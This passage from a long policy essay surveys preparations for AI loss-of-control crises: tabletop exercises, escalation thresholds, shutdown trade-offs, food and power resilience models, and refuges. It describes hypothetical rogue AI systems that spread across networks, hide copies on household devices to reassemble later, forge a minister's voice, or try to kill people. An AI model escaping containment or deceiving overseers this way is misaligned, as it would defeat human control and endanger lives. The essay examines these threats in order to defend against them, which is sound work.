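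| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | Time lost on diplomacy while AI agents spread |
| A rogue AI system | Work with China at once to lock down networks | Giving the real attacker a view of American defences |

Smith and colleagues note that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive responses.

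The players also wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable systems, but doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

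Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

RAND withheld the attacker's identity and asked players about it, so they unsurprisingly talked about it a lot. The more useful finding is that their preferred responses were incompatible. The delay in the story also seems realistic, since OpenAI took four days to link the announced break-in at Hugging Face to one of its own models.

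Knowing the attacker may not be enough to stop an attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a company released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model.

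### What the written plans settle

RAND's main report on emergency planning, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends what governments and developers should work out together, but does not provide a plan that an official could follow during a crisis.

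The same year, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees of severity. "Deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to stop. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

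Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks adjusted for inflation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) similarly defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Such definitions help people sort past events and decide what to prepare for, but they are of little use as warnings because the damage has to happen first. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early signs of something much worse.

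A better alarm would respond to what an AI system is doing. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding whether to involve other countries. For some events, officials would skip the full assessment and escalate at once, before confirming any harm. These events include the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels, starting with no signs of trouble in research, testing or use. This scale is useful if danger grows step by step, but if it jumps suddenly, the first visible sign might already be at the top level.

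Most of Apollo's playbook is about prevention. Before deploying an AI system, an organisation should consider how dangerous a failure would be in that setting, what the system could do there, and what permissions it needs. A power company might let an AI agent read maintenance records but not operate switches. Stix and colleagues expect competition to erode such limits until a single malfunction could cause loss of control. They recommend "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" for that situation and refer readers to other works, including the RAND report, for details. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a separate blueprint for handling AI incidents, which draws on nuclear power, aviation and biosafety.

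| What people must agree beforehand | Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Stix and colleagues (Apollo) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as loss of control | A shared definition and criteria for detecting it | Three degrees of severity, with a dollar threshold for the lowest |
| When to escalate | Clear protocols at each developer, with regular exercises | Left to emergency plans |
| Whom to contact | Reporting channels, protection for whistleblowers, and coordination between countries | Left to emergency plans |
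| Who may act | Developers prepare containment; governments coordinate | Organisations limit what each system may do before using it |
| How to contain the system | Fast and flexible measures, still to be developed | Restricted access, monitoring and emergency plans |
| How to communicate if networks are compromised | Not among the main recommendations | Left to emergency plans |

The last row is a serious omission for a crisis in which an AI system may control the network. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups noted that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, but all four proposed responses that needed large-scale coordination. A plan could require radios that work without the internet, printed contact lists, and code words that people exchange in person and use only once. The code words matter because an AI system may be able to imitate a minister's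 voice. The plan should also state what each site does if nobody answers.

### What AI companies are preparing for

AI companies have also begun planning for a catastrophe, but apparently with a different emphasis. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

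| Report | What the companies have confirmed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI holds exercises on possible crises | Confirmed; a spokesperson said teams work through a range of scenarios |
| Many leading researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable | OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable |
| Anthropic executives are doing similar planning | Anthropic declined to comment |
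| The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress | No confirmation |
| Many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months | No confirmation; the insiders are unnamed |

If Curi's account is right, the companies are preparing mainly for the political aftermath of a disaster and want to influence the laws Congress would turn to. This could produce better laws than a panicked Congress would write alone, but the companies have an interest in mild ones. This strategy also depends on Congress still functioning. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't show whether its teams practise restoring services, stopping a model without normal communications, or only answering reporters' questions.

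A formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents is a basic part of preparation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not yet have one in September 2026 but was working on it.

### What the exercises take for granted

Scenario writers decide which problems the players can discover. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American disaster planning, where 12 of 15 official scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but did not plan for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

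Work on loss of control relies on a small group of people and sources. Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of electromagnetic pulses and other last resorts, also worked on Robot Insurgency. The European exercises drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Stephen Clare worked on both. These researchers may be right, but agreement between their exercises is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

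To reduce this bias, Mengesha and colleagues choose a few yes-or-no features in advance and write a scenario for every combination, so three features give eight scenarios for each type of threat. Their features include whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval, but not whether the government or the telephones still work. The ratings also assume a competent government, so the method leaves out the worlds that matter most to a tail bet.

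Their pilot results are still worrying for ordinary plans. They rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 has a 90% chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is

0.9^12 ≈ 28%.

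Raising that to 90% would require each capability to work about 99.1% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as illustrative because their own small team produced them and no capability received more than two ratings. The calculation is also all-or-nothing, so it may understate the good a partial response would do.

Players in a tabletop exercise know there is a crisis, because someone has invited them to discuss it. The exercise therefore doesn't test whether they would recognise that an odd technical fault was an emergency, which is the step that failed at OpenAI on 4 July. An unannounced drill could test this by hiding a few signs of a rogue agent among a week's ordinary alerts.

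Records of real emergencies provide another check. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010) developed a way to measure a response system's reliability and tried it on reports written after real incidents. Researchers could study the July incident the same way, recording which steps failed and how often similar steps fail elsewhere. For now, there are too few comparable AI incidents to estimate a failure rate.

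### An exercise with nobody in charge

In both Robot Insurgency and the European exercises, the players began in one room with the authority to advise or govern. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may have a quick way to identify the attacker, better-protected infrastructure, or ready-made plans to criticise. These runs would show which preparations help a working government, but the players would still be able to meet in all of them.

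An exercise for a world without central authority could put the managers of a data centre, a power company, a hospital and a county emergency office in separate buildings. The organisers would cut their phones and internet and give each team different, partly contradictory information. Some messages would be forgeries, including an order from a supposed government minister to switch everything back on. No team would have authority over the others, and they could contact each other only by radio or messenger.

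Observers could measure how long the data centre took to turn off both its grid supply and its generators, how many teams obeyed a forged order, and whether one team's decision harmed another. For example, the power company might stop the AI system by cutting off a district that includes the hospital. The organisers could give half of the groups, chosen at random, sealed instructions at the start for what to do if they lose contact. If those groups did no better than the others, that would be good evidence against relying on such instructions. The organisers would have to keep one working phone for real accidents, so the isolation would never be complete.

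Nobody appears to have published an exercise of this kind on loss of control. The closest precedent may be a 2018 exercise on Plum Island, off New York, in which DARPA had researchers and utility crews restart a small, real power grid while a team of hackers attacked it. They also had to set up emergency communications. The crews had to make the equipment work, so a facilitator could not simply declare that they had succeeded. But they were expecting a blackout, and they knew who was in charge.

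## Models of keeping people supplied when infrastructure fails

A power company that cuts off a district to stop an AI system also cuts off the district's hospital, water pumps and shops. Stocks of food, medicine, water and fuel would help more people survive a breakdown, whether a hostile AI system, a war or a solar storm had caused it. They would also make it easier for leaders to order a shutdown, because fewer people would die from it.

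### How supplies affect the decision to shut down

The second argument is central to Gruetzemacher's case for resilience. Leaders will order drastic containment only if it is clearly better than doing nothing, so they are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if fewer people would die from it. This applies to hostile AI systems but not to accidents, since automatic circuit breakers work without anyone's approval.

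The shutdown threshold from the section on legal powers, p > C/(eL), gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people (L) and that a two-month national power shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it (e). C is the number of people the shutdown itself would kill.

| Preparation | Deaths from the shutdown | Deaths from the catastrophe | Probability at which a shutdown is justified |
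|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 100 million | 20% |
| Good supplies | 1 million | 100 million | 2% |
| Good supplies that also halve the deaths from the catastrophe | 1 million | 50 million | 4% |

An alarm with a 9% chance of being real would justify the shutdown in a prepared country but not in an unprepared one. The last row shows a complication that Gruetzemacher does not discuss. If an AI system attacked mainly by cutting off food and power, the same supplies would also make the attack less deadly. If they reduced deaths from the attack and from the shutdown by the same proportion, the probability needed to justify a shutdown would not change, although far fewer people would die in either case.

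Gruetzemacher offers no evidence that leaders weigh deaths this way. An official who mainly fears blame or lost revenue may hesitate even if the warehouses are full.

Supplies also determine how long a shutdown can last. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue system that hides pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once people relax their precautions. Restoring everything too early would let the system return. The surest remedy would be to leave some measures in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks. People could keep searching for hidden copies only as long as they could live without what they had switched off.

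### Living without industry

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, is a nonprofit that David Denkenberger co-founded to work on feeding people after a global catastrophe. In its most relevant work here, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) consider two scenarios, one in which nearly all the world's industry stops and one in which a tenth of it does. The cause could be an extreme solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stay at home. They add that people might cut off the world's electricity themselves to stop a rogue AI system.

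The world has only a few months of stored food, but replacing a large transformer can take months or years. Protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and doing so worldwide perhaps $100 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore studied a much cheaper plan for surviving a grid failure.

Farmers would grow more beans, peas and peanuts, which take nitrogen from the air, and use wood ash as fertiliser. They would favour crops such as potatoes that yield many calories per hectare. To clear forest without machinery, they could cut a ring of bark from each tree, let the tree dry out and burn it.

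Denkenberger and colleagues expect yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year, as before industrialisation, and say this could feed everyone. A rough calculation supports them but leaves little margin. The world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would produce about 2 billion tonnes, and 8 billion people eating 2,100 calories a day would need about 1.6 billion. Seed, spoilage and feed for working animals could easily use up the difference. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded that non-industrial methods could feed the world several times over, but that would presumably also require new farmland or other foods.

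Transport may be harder than farming, because most people live far from the fields. The plan includes fitting cargo ships with sails, using cattle and horses to pull cars, and moving city dwellers to the countryside. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) found in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, shelter and medicine in the short and medium term. The claim about medicine is the least convincing, since people who need insulin or dialysis depend on factories and electricity.

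These measures would help only if people knew about them. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten shortwave radio stations that can broadcast across oceans and 4,000 receivers with backup power, each connected to a laptop and printer. About 80% of the world's population could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The equipment would cost about $5 million. The first broadcast would tell people that there was a plan and that they should not panic, followed by instructions for treating water, keeping warm and making farm tools.

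### The comparison with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared how this plan and AI safety work would affect humanity's long-term potential. They think that losing industry would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that civilisation might never recover, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached fossil fuels.

The model has two versions. The first relies largely on Denkenberger's estimates and a 2018 poll at an effective altruism conference. Anders Sandberg, a co-author at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the numbers for the second. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

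| Input | Model 1 (Denkenberger and poll) | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plan | $10–70 million | $5–150 million |
| Years it stays useful | 10–50 | 5–50 |
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry | 0.01–1% | 0.05–0.15% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry | 0.1–10% | 0.1–1% |
| Long-term potential lost if nearly all industry stops | 3–30% | 5–10% |
| Long-term potential lost if a tenth of industry stops | 0.03–40% | 0.001–0.1% |
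| Share of the first loss that the plan prevents | 40% on average, calculated from the poll | 1–5% |
| Share of the second loss that the plan prevents | 3–30% | 2–10% |

The full calculation draws thousands of random values from these ranges, but multiplying the averages gives a good idea of how it works. For a loss of nearly all industry, the benefit is roughly

yearly chance × years × potential lost × share prevented.

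In Model 1 this is 0.3% × 25 × 16% × 40%, or about 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential. In Model 2 it is 0.09% × 20 × 7% × 3%, or about 0.004%. The Model 1 result is more than a hundred times the Model 2 result. The largest part of the gap, a factor of 13, comes from different estimates of how much the plan would help.

The comparison is with one more dollar for AI safety after the field has spent $3 billion.

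| Money spent on the plan | Model 1: value compared with AI safety | Model 1: chance of being the better buy | Model 2: value compared with AI safety | Model 2: chance of being the better buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| The average dollar | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last dollar | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

In Model 2, the average dollar spent on keeping people supplied has a lower expected value than a dollar spent on AI safety, but a 76% chance of doing more good. A small chance of enormous benefits raises the expected value of AI safety spending.

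### Subjective inputs

The 99% figure is much less firm than it sounds, because it describes the spread of the guesses that went into the model, not the chance that the conclusion is true. The poll asked people who had just heard a presentation on the subject to choose between ranges as broad as "10% to 100%", and Denkenberger and colleagues recorded everyone who chose that range as 30%. For the loss of a tenth of industry, Model 1 uses estimates from a survey about a 10% food shortage, which is a different event. As a result, losing a tenth of industry in the model does nearly as much long-term damage on average (13%) as losing almost all of it (16%).

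The probabilities are also uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the chance of a solar storm like that of 1859 at 0.033% a year, and another that gives 0.1% a year for a storm twenty times as powerful. They found no numerical estimates for several other causes.

They acknowledge that errors in the model itself would reduce their confidence, and that many of the methods are untested. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when they set seven inputs to pessimistic values in Model 1 and four in Model 2, so no single guess about those inputs decides the result.

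However, the advantage of the next dollar depends heavily on how much has already been spent, which that test leaves out. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, and they count less than $100,000 of earlier work. They mention that tens of millions of dollars spent on organic farming and on open designs for machinery might also be relevant. If earlier spending were $10 million and the average value of the plan stayed the same, the next dollar in Model 2 would be worth somewhat less than a dollar spent on AI safety.

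The AI side of the comparison is also out of date. The paper describes existing AI as able to do only specific tasks, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A higher risk from AI would raise the value of AI safety work, but it would also raise the chance that people need to shut down the grid.

Some critics have asked whether losing industry might benefit the long-term future by setting back AI development more than AI safety research. Supporters of the plan reply that a world without industry could sustain few researchers of any kind, and those few would be doing mathematics on paper.

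A much weaker argument is easier to accept, which is that a plan costing $30 million needs to do only 1% as much good as $3 billion of AI safety work to do the same average good per dollar. That is a decent reason to pay for radios, printed instructions and trials with people who have never farmed. The trials would also narrow the largest difference between the two models.

### Newer models of food and power

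More recent studies rely less on opinion. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model, fitted to data on current farms worldwide, to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat without industrial supplies. In the first year, when farmers could ration the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. After that, they would be 35 to 48% below normal. Some regions of Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer of these supplies.

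People could make up part of the loss by eating maize and soybeans that now go to animals. But Moersdorf and colleagues think they probably underestimated the damage because they had no suitable data on improved crop varieties. A wheat farmer in Kansas who suddenly had to work without machines would also lack the tools, animals and experience of farms that already do.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled how failures spread between the American electricity grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. If the grid recovered from a cyberattack within weeks or a few months, there would probably still be enough calories for everyone, provided people shared them fairly. A recovery that took a year could lead to famine. Blouin and colleagues checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts,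 but those were far shorter than a year.

Fair sharing is a hard condition to meet. A country with 2,200 calories per person per day has enough for everyone to eat, but if the better-placed half of the population takes 3,000 each, the other half gets 1,400.

Imports may not fill the gap. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) model food trade after a global loss of infrastructure and find that most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their imports. They assume that a country whose harvest falls by 40% also exports 40% less, and they leave out prices and transport failures. These assumptions seem optimistic. After a 40% loss, a country that normally harvests 100 tonnes and exports 30 would harvest 60 and still export 18, leaving 42 for people who used to have 70. Its government would more likely stop exports altogether.

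A small direct loss can also spread through supply chains. One study found that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industry but reduce industrial output by 25%, according to ALLFED's review of its work in 2025. A government that planned to shut down only a few essential industries might therefore stop many others. Two other ALLFED projects that year were about turning a household oven into a wood-burning heater and generating electricity with cars that run on wood gas.

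Some food research covers the opposite problem, in which farming fails but industry still works. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that, with some warning, American factories could probably make enough food for the country without any crops. This could save many lives after an attack with a crop disease, but it would be useless in a power shutdown.

Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on the research on feeding people after a catastrophe, and he doubts that existing emergency plans would work on a national scale. In his framework, he gives even less attention to medicine supplies and to winter heating in places that depend on natural gas, and leaves both to later work.

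### Programmes called AI resilience

The programmes that now go by the name "AI resilience" mostly do something else. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, sets out the plans of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It was finalising more than $130 million in initial grants, and expects to spend $25 billion in the years ahead on AI resilience and on curing diseases. The resilience programme starts with four areas:

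- biological threats, including early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air
- cybersecurity, especially for important organisations that can't afford strong defences
- the safety of AI models, including independent testing
- the effects of AI on young people.

The first two would help keep essential services going. Good masks might persuade power workers to come in during a deadly pandemic, and better security might keep a small water company running. But Zaremba mentions no programme for supplying people with food, water or power once the usual systems have failed. ALLFED, which works on this problem, had to halve its budget in 2025 after losing much of its funding from one donor. Its $30 million plan would cost less than a quarter of the Foundation's initial grants.

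Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added building codes, fire brigades and circuit breakers. Those protections came after many fires and electrocutions that societies survived. The comparison supports preparing for frequent, limited harm, but it is little help in preparing for a first disaster that leaves no time to learn.

RAND's two 2026 papers also focus on worlds where states and markets keep working. Jackson treats resilience as a competitive advantage, because a country that adopts AI later but has fewer accidents may gain more from it in the long run. Jackson deliberately examines futures between great abundance and human extinction, and recommends action by households, companies and local authorities as well as national governments.

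In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) fear that countries will take risks that could lead to war if they believe the first to build human-level AI will dominate the rest. Taking the Cold War as their model, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. A country that expects to withstand whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack first.

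Backup infrastructure can conflict with an emergency shutdown of AI systems. Extra generators and spare data centres would help an AI industry survive a foreign attack, but they would also help a rogue AI system survive an attempt to switch it off. Food and water stocks don't have this drawback, because they make people less dependent on the systems that may have to be shut down.

### Without governments, payments or networks

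The table gives judgements on how each preparation would fare if one of these systems failed.

| Preparation | Without networks | Without payments | Without a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and local stocks | Works | Works | Works until the stocks run out or somebody takes them |
| Shortwave radio and printed instructions | Works | Works | Partly; people have to trust the broadcast |
| Farming by hand and with animals | Works | Partly; farmers need some other reason to share | Partly; moving millions of people needs coordination |
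| Food from factories | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Masks and air cleaners already in place | Works, if air cleaners have power | Works | Works until they wear out |
| AI-assisted software repair | Mostly fails | Partly | Partly |
| AGI Rideout | Partly; military networks may survive | Partly | Fails |

Even ALLFED's plan needs more government than its simple tools suggest. Denkenberger and colleagues budget for governments to negotiate in advance where people would go, and Blouin's encouraging result for short blackouts depends on somebody distributing food fairly. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 works on surviving global catastrophes, describes effective governance as the factor that "all else is downstream from". The review counted a factor if even one work linked it to resilience, so it is better evidence of what researchers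 believe than of how much each factor matters.

The same review also links resilience to decentralised decisions and trust between people, which could partly make up for a missing national government. A town could agree beforehand on who opens the food store, how much each household gets, and what its paper ration cards look like. This would help little if a neighbouring city had no food and no agreement with the town.

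### A system that is trying to remove people

Extra food helps people survive an accident or a limited war, but it may not help against an AI system trying to kill them. Such a system could burn the warehouses, poison the water or release a disease. Many researchers would add that people would have no chance against a superintelligence, however much food they had stored.

Gruetzemacher replies that resilience could remove the easiest routes to a takeover and make the remaining ones harder to plan. Supplies would also make containment a better deterrent, because a threat to shut down the grid is not credible if everyone knows the shutdown would kill millions of people. The supplies could therefore reduce the risk of an attack even if nobody ever used them.

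The reply's argument that stocks would make an attack harder is fairly strong. If people could live without the grid for a year instead of three months, an AI system that planned to starve them would have to keep the power off four times as long, while people searched for it and cut off its electricity. Stocks in millions of homes would also be much harder to destroy than stocks in twenty warehouses.

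Deterrence is more doubtful, because a system might wait until it was stronger. That would give people more time but also make the eventual attack more dangerous. Food supplies, however large, would not deter a system that had a faster way to kill people than starvation.

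## Historical and comparative evidence on refuges

Food stocks can keep millions of people alive through a breakdown, while a refuge protects a much smaller group in case everyone else dies or loses the means to rebuild. An ordinary shelter only has to keep its occupants alive, but in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) expects a refuge to aid the recovery as well. Its occupants have to feed themselves afterwards, raise children and eventually restore some kind of civilisation, so their ages, skills and tools matter as much as the thickness of the walls.

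### The case for building refuges

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) argues that most deaths in a very large disaster might come from the social collapse that follows. In his illustrative model, only one in fifty survivors of the disaster also survives the collapse.

Hanson assumes that humanity would continue if 100 people survived close together, though he says he chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily". Genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Jason Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes, also used the figure of 100 to argue for a permanently occupied refuge. Repopulating the Earth would take thousands of years, which Matheny considered a small setback compared with extinction.

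The founding groups are weaker evidence than they seem. Geneticists can study only the groups whose descendants survived, and many others of the same size may have died out. The founders also had skills suited to the land they settled, which engineers and office workers leaving a bunker would lack. Hanson therefore suggests stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would take turns living inside and keep up their skills while outside. He thinks that once their descendants were farming, they could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

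The exact minimum matters less than one might expect. Hanson's model extends the pattern of past war deaths to disasters that kill nearly everyone. The yearly chance that fewer than s people survive is then

P(survivors < s) = k × s^α,

where k is a constant and α is about 0.41. If 50 people were enough instead of 100, extinction would be about 25% less likely. Hanson says that lowering the minimum from 1,000 to 10, perhaps with a sperm bank, would be like making such disasters fifty times rarer. That appears to be a slip, because the formula gives 100^0.41, or about 6.6.

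In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) draws on engineering, where designers add barriers that work whatever goes wrong, such as lifeboats on a ship. Jebari thinks sealed underground refuges could do the same for humanity, including against disasters nobody has thought of.

### Beckstead's three conditions

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that:

1. a global catastrophe will occur
2. people in the refuge will survive it
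3. they will then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone.

If any of these is false, there is no special reason to build the refuge. Beckstead sorts the catastrophes that researchers had proposed by whether a refuge's occupants would both survive and be needed.

| Type of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive ("overkill") | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology, some physics disasters | Little, because the occupants die too |
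| Too mild ("underkill") | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Little, because plenty of people outside can rebuild |
| Wrong in kind | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, because the environment stays damaged for too long |
| Intense destruction that a few might survive | Engineered pandemics, bombs that spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt | Possibly the only survivors, though this is unlikely |
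| Global food crisis | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear winter | A secret food store that nobody else can claim |
| Social collapse | A pandemic or war far worse than any so far | A group that is already organised |

Beckstead is doubtful even about the last three. People in a refuge would be the sole survivors of a pandemic only if the pathogen reached the most isolated peoples on Earth. In a food crisis, an armed group that seized a grain elevator might last as long as people in a refuge. After a collapse, a refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills, and its main advantage would be having people, supplies and tools in one place. Beckstead guesses that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear risk and food would do more good, but does not set out the case in detail.

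The conditions are also hard to meet together, because if a refuge can survive a disaster, people outside it usually can too.

| Catastrophe | Chance the refuge survives | Chance outsiders cannot recover alone | Chance the refuge makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Moderate | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Average | 47.5% | 48% | 2.8% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 23%, which is eight times too high. Supporters who estimate each condition separately can easily make this mistake.

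Beckstead discusses AI very briefly. He places runaway AI among the overkill scenarios because such a powerful hostile force would "probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". This is reasonable for a system trying to kill everyone, but AI could also cause a pandemic or a social collapse, which belong in other rows.

### Places that already do part of the job

Several groups already live, or could live, in something like a refuge. According to Beckstead, Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, which have room for its whole population plus a million more people, and enough food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and have little exposure to outside diseases.

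These examples show that governments can house large numbers of people underground and that a crew can live in a sealed vessel for months. They give much less reason for optimism about recovery. Officials might not reach their bunkers in time after a missile warning. The American government built Mount Weather, one of the best-known bunkers, for men only, and submarine crews were also all male for a long time. Uncontacted peoples could probably continue the species, but they might never rebuild an industrial society, and we don't know whether they would want to.

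Secrecy has a poor record too. The US government hid a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel, until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s.

### Islands that closed their borders

Islands provide better evidence because some of them faced a real catastrophe. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compares 11 Pacific jurisdictions, four of which kept every passenger and crew member under observation before letting them ashore. The table gives some of the results.

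| Place | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | About 220 |

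Fiji and Tahiti released travellers who had no symptoms, and the virus got in. American Samoa kept it out until 1920 and even then recorded no deaths. Quarantine cannot explain all of the striking contrast with Western Samoa, which also lacked food and medical help. New Zealand did fairly well without systematic controls, so poverty, crowding or earlier immunity probably also mattered.

Successes were also unusual. *Back to the Future*, a review of the lessons of 1918, reports that most maritime quarantines failed because governments imposed them too late or infected people got through before showing symptoms. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* reports a few other successes, such as the island of Yerba Buena off San Francisco and parts of Iceland.

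By 2009 airlines served nearly every Pacific country and territory, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* judged timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. This proved too pessimistic during COVID-19, when most Pacific islands closed their borders quickly and their region had very few excess deaths.

In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied 193 countries and territories during 2020 and 2021. Five of them (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it. Their age-adjusted excess deaths averaged −2.1 per 100,000 people, slightly fewer deaths than normal, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. Islands did much better than other places, and islands that kept their borders closed for longer had fewer deaths. However, among the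 19 islands with data on government corruption, the benefit of longer closure stopped being statistically significant once Boyd and colleagues accounted for corruption. Well-run governments may have handled the pandemic better in general, including closing borders.

A refuge can have land borders. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, give the examples of China, which borders 14 countries, and Western Australia. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 8,011 in New South Wales. Baum and Adams call both China and Western Australia "open" refuges because they kept trading, whereas "closed" refuges allow no contact. The more infectious Omicron variant then made it much harder to keep the virus out. Western Australia gave up its policy in March 2022, after vaccinating most people, and a severe lockdown in Shanghai caused food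 shortages.

These places kept a disease out, but none of them had to rebuild a civilisation afterwards. Their success also depended on capable governments, which would be missing in many tail scenarios. Closing borders to travellers also does not keep out software. Islands that closed their airports in 2020 kept their internet connections, which an AI system could use to enter.

### Which islands would do best

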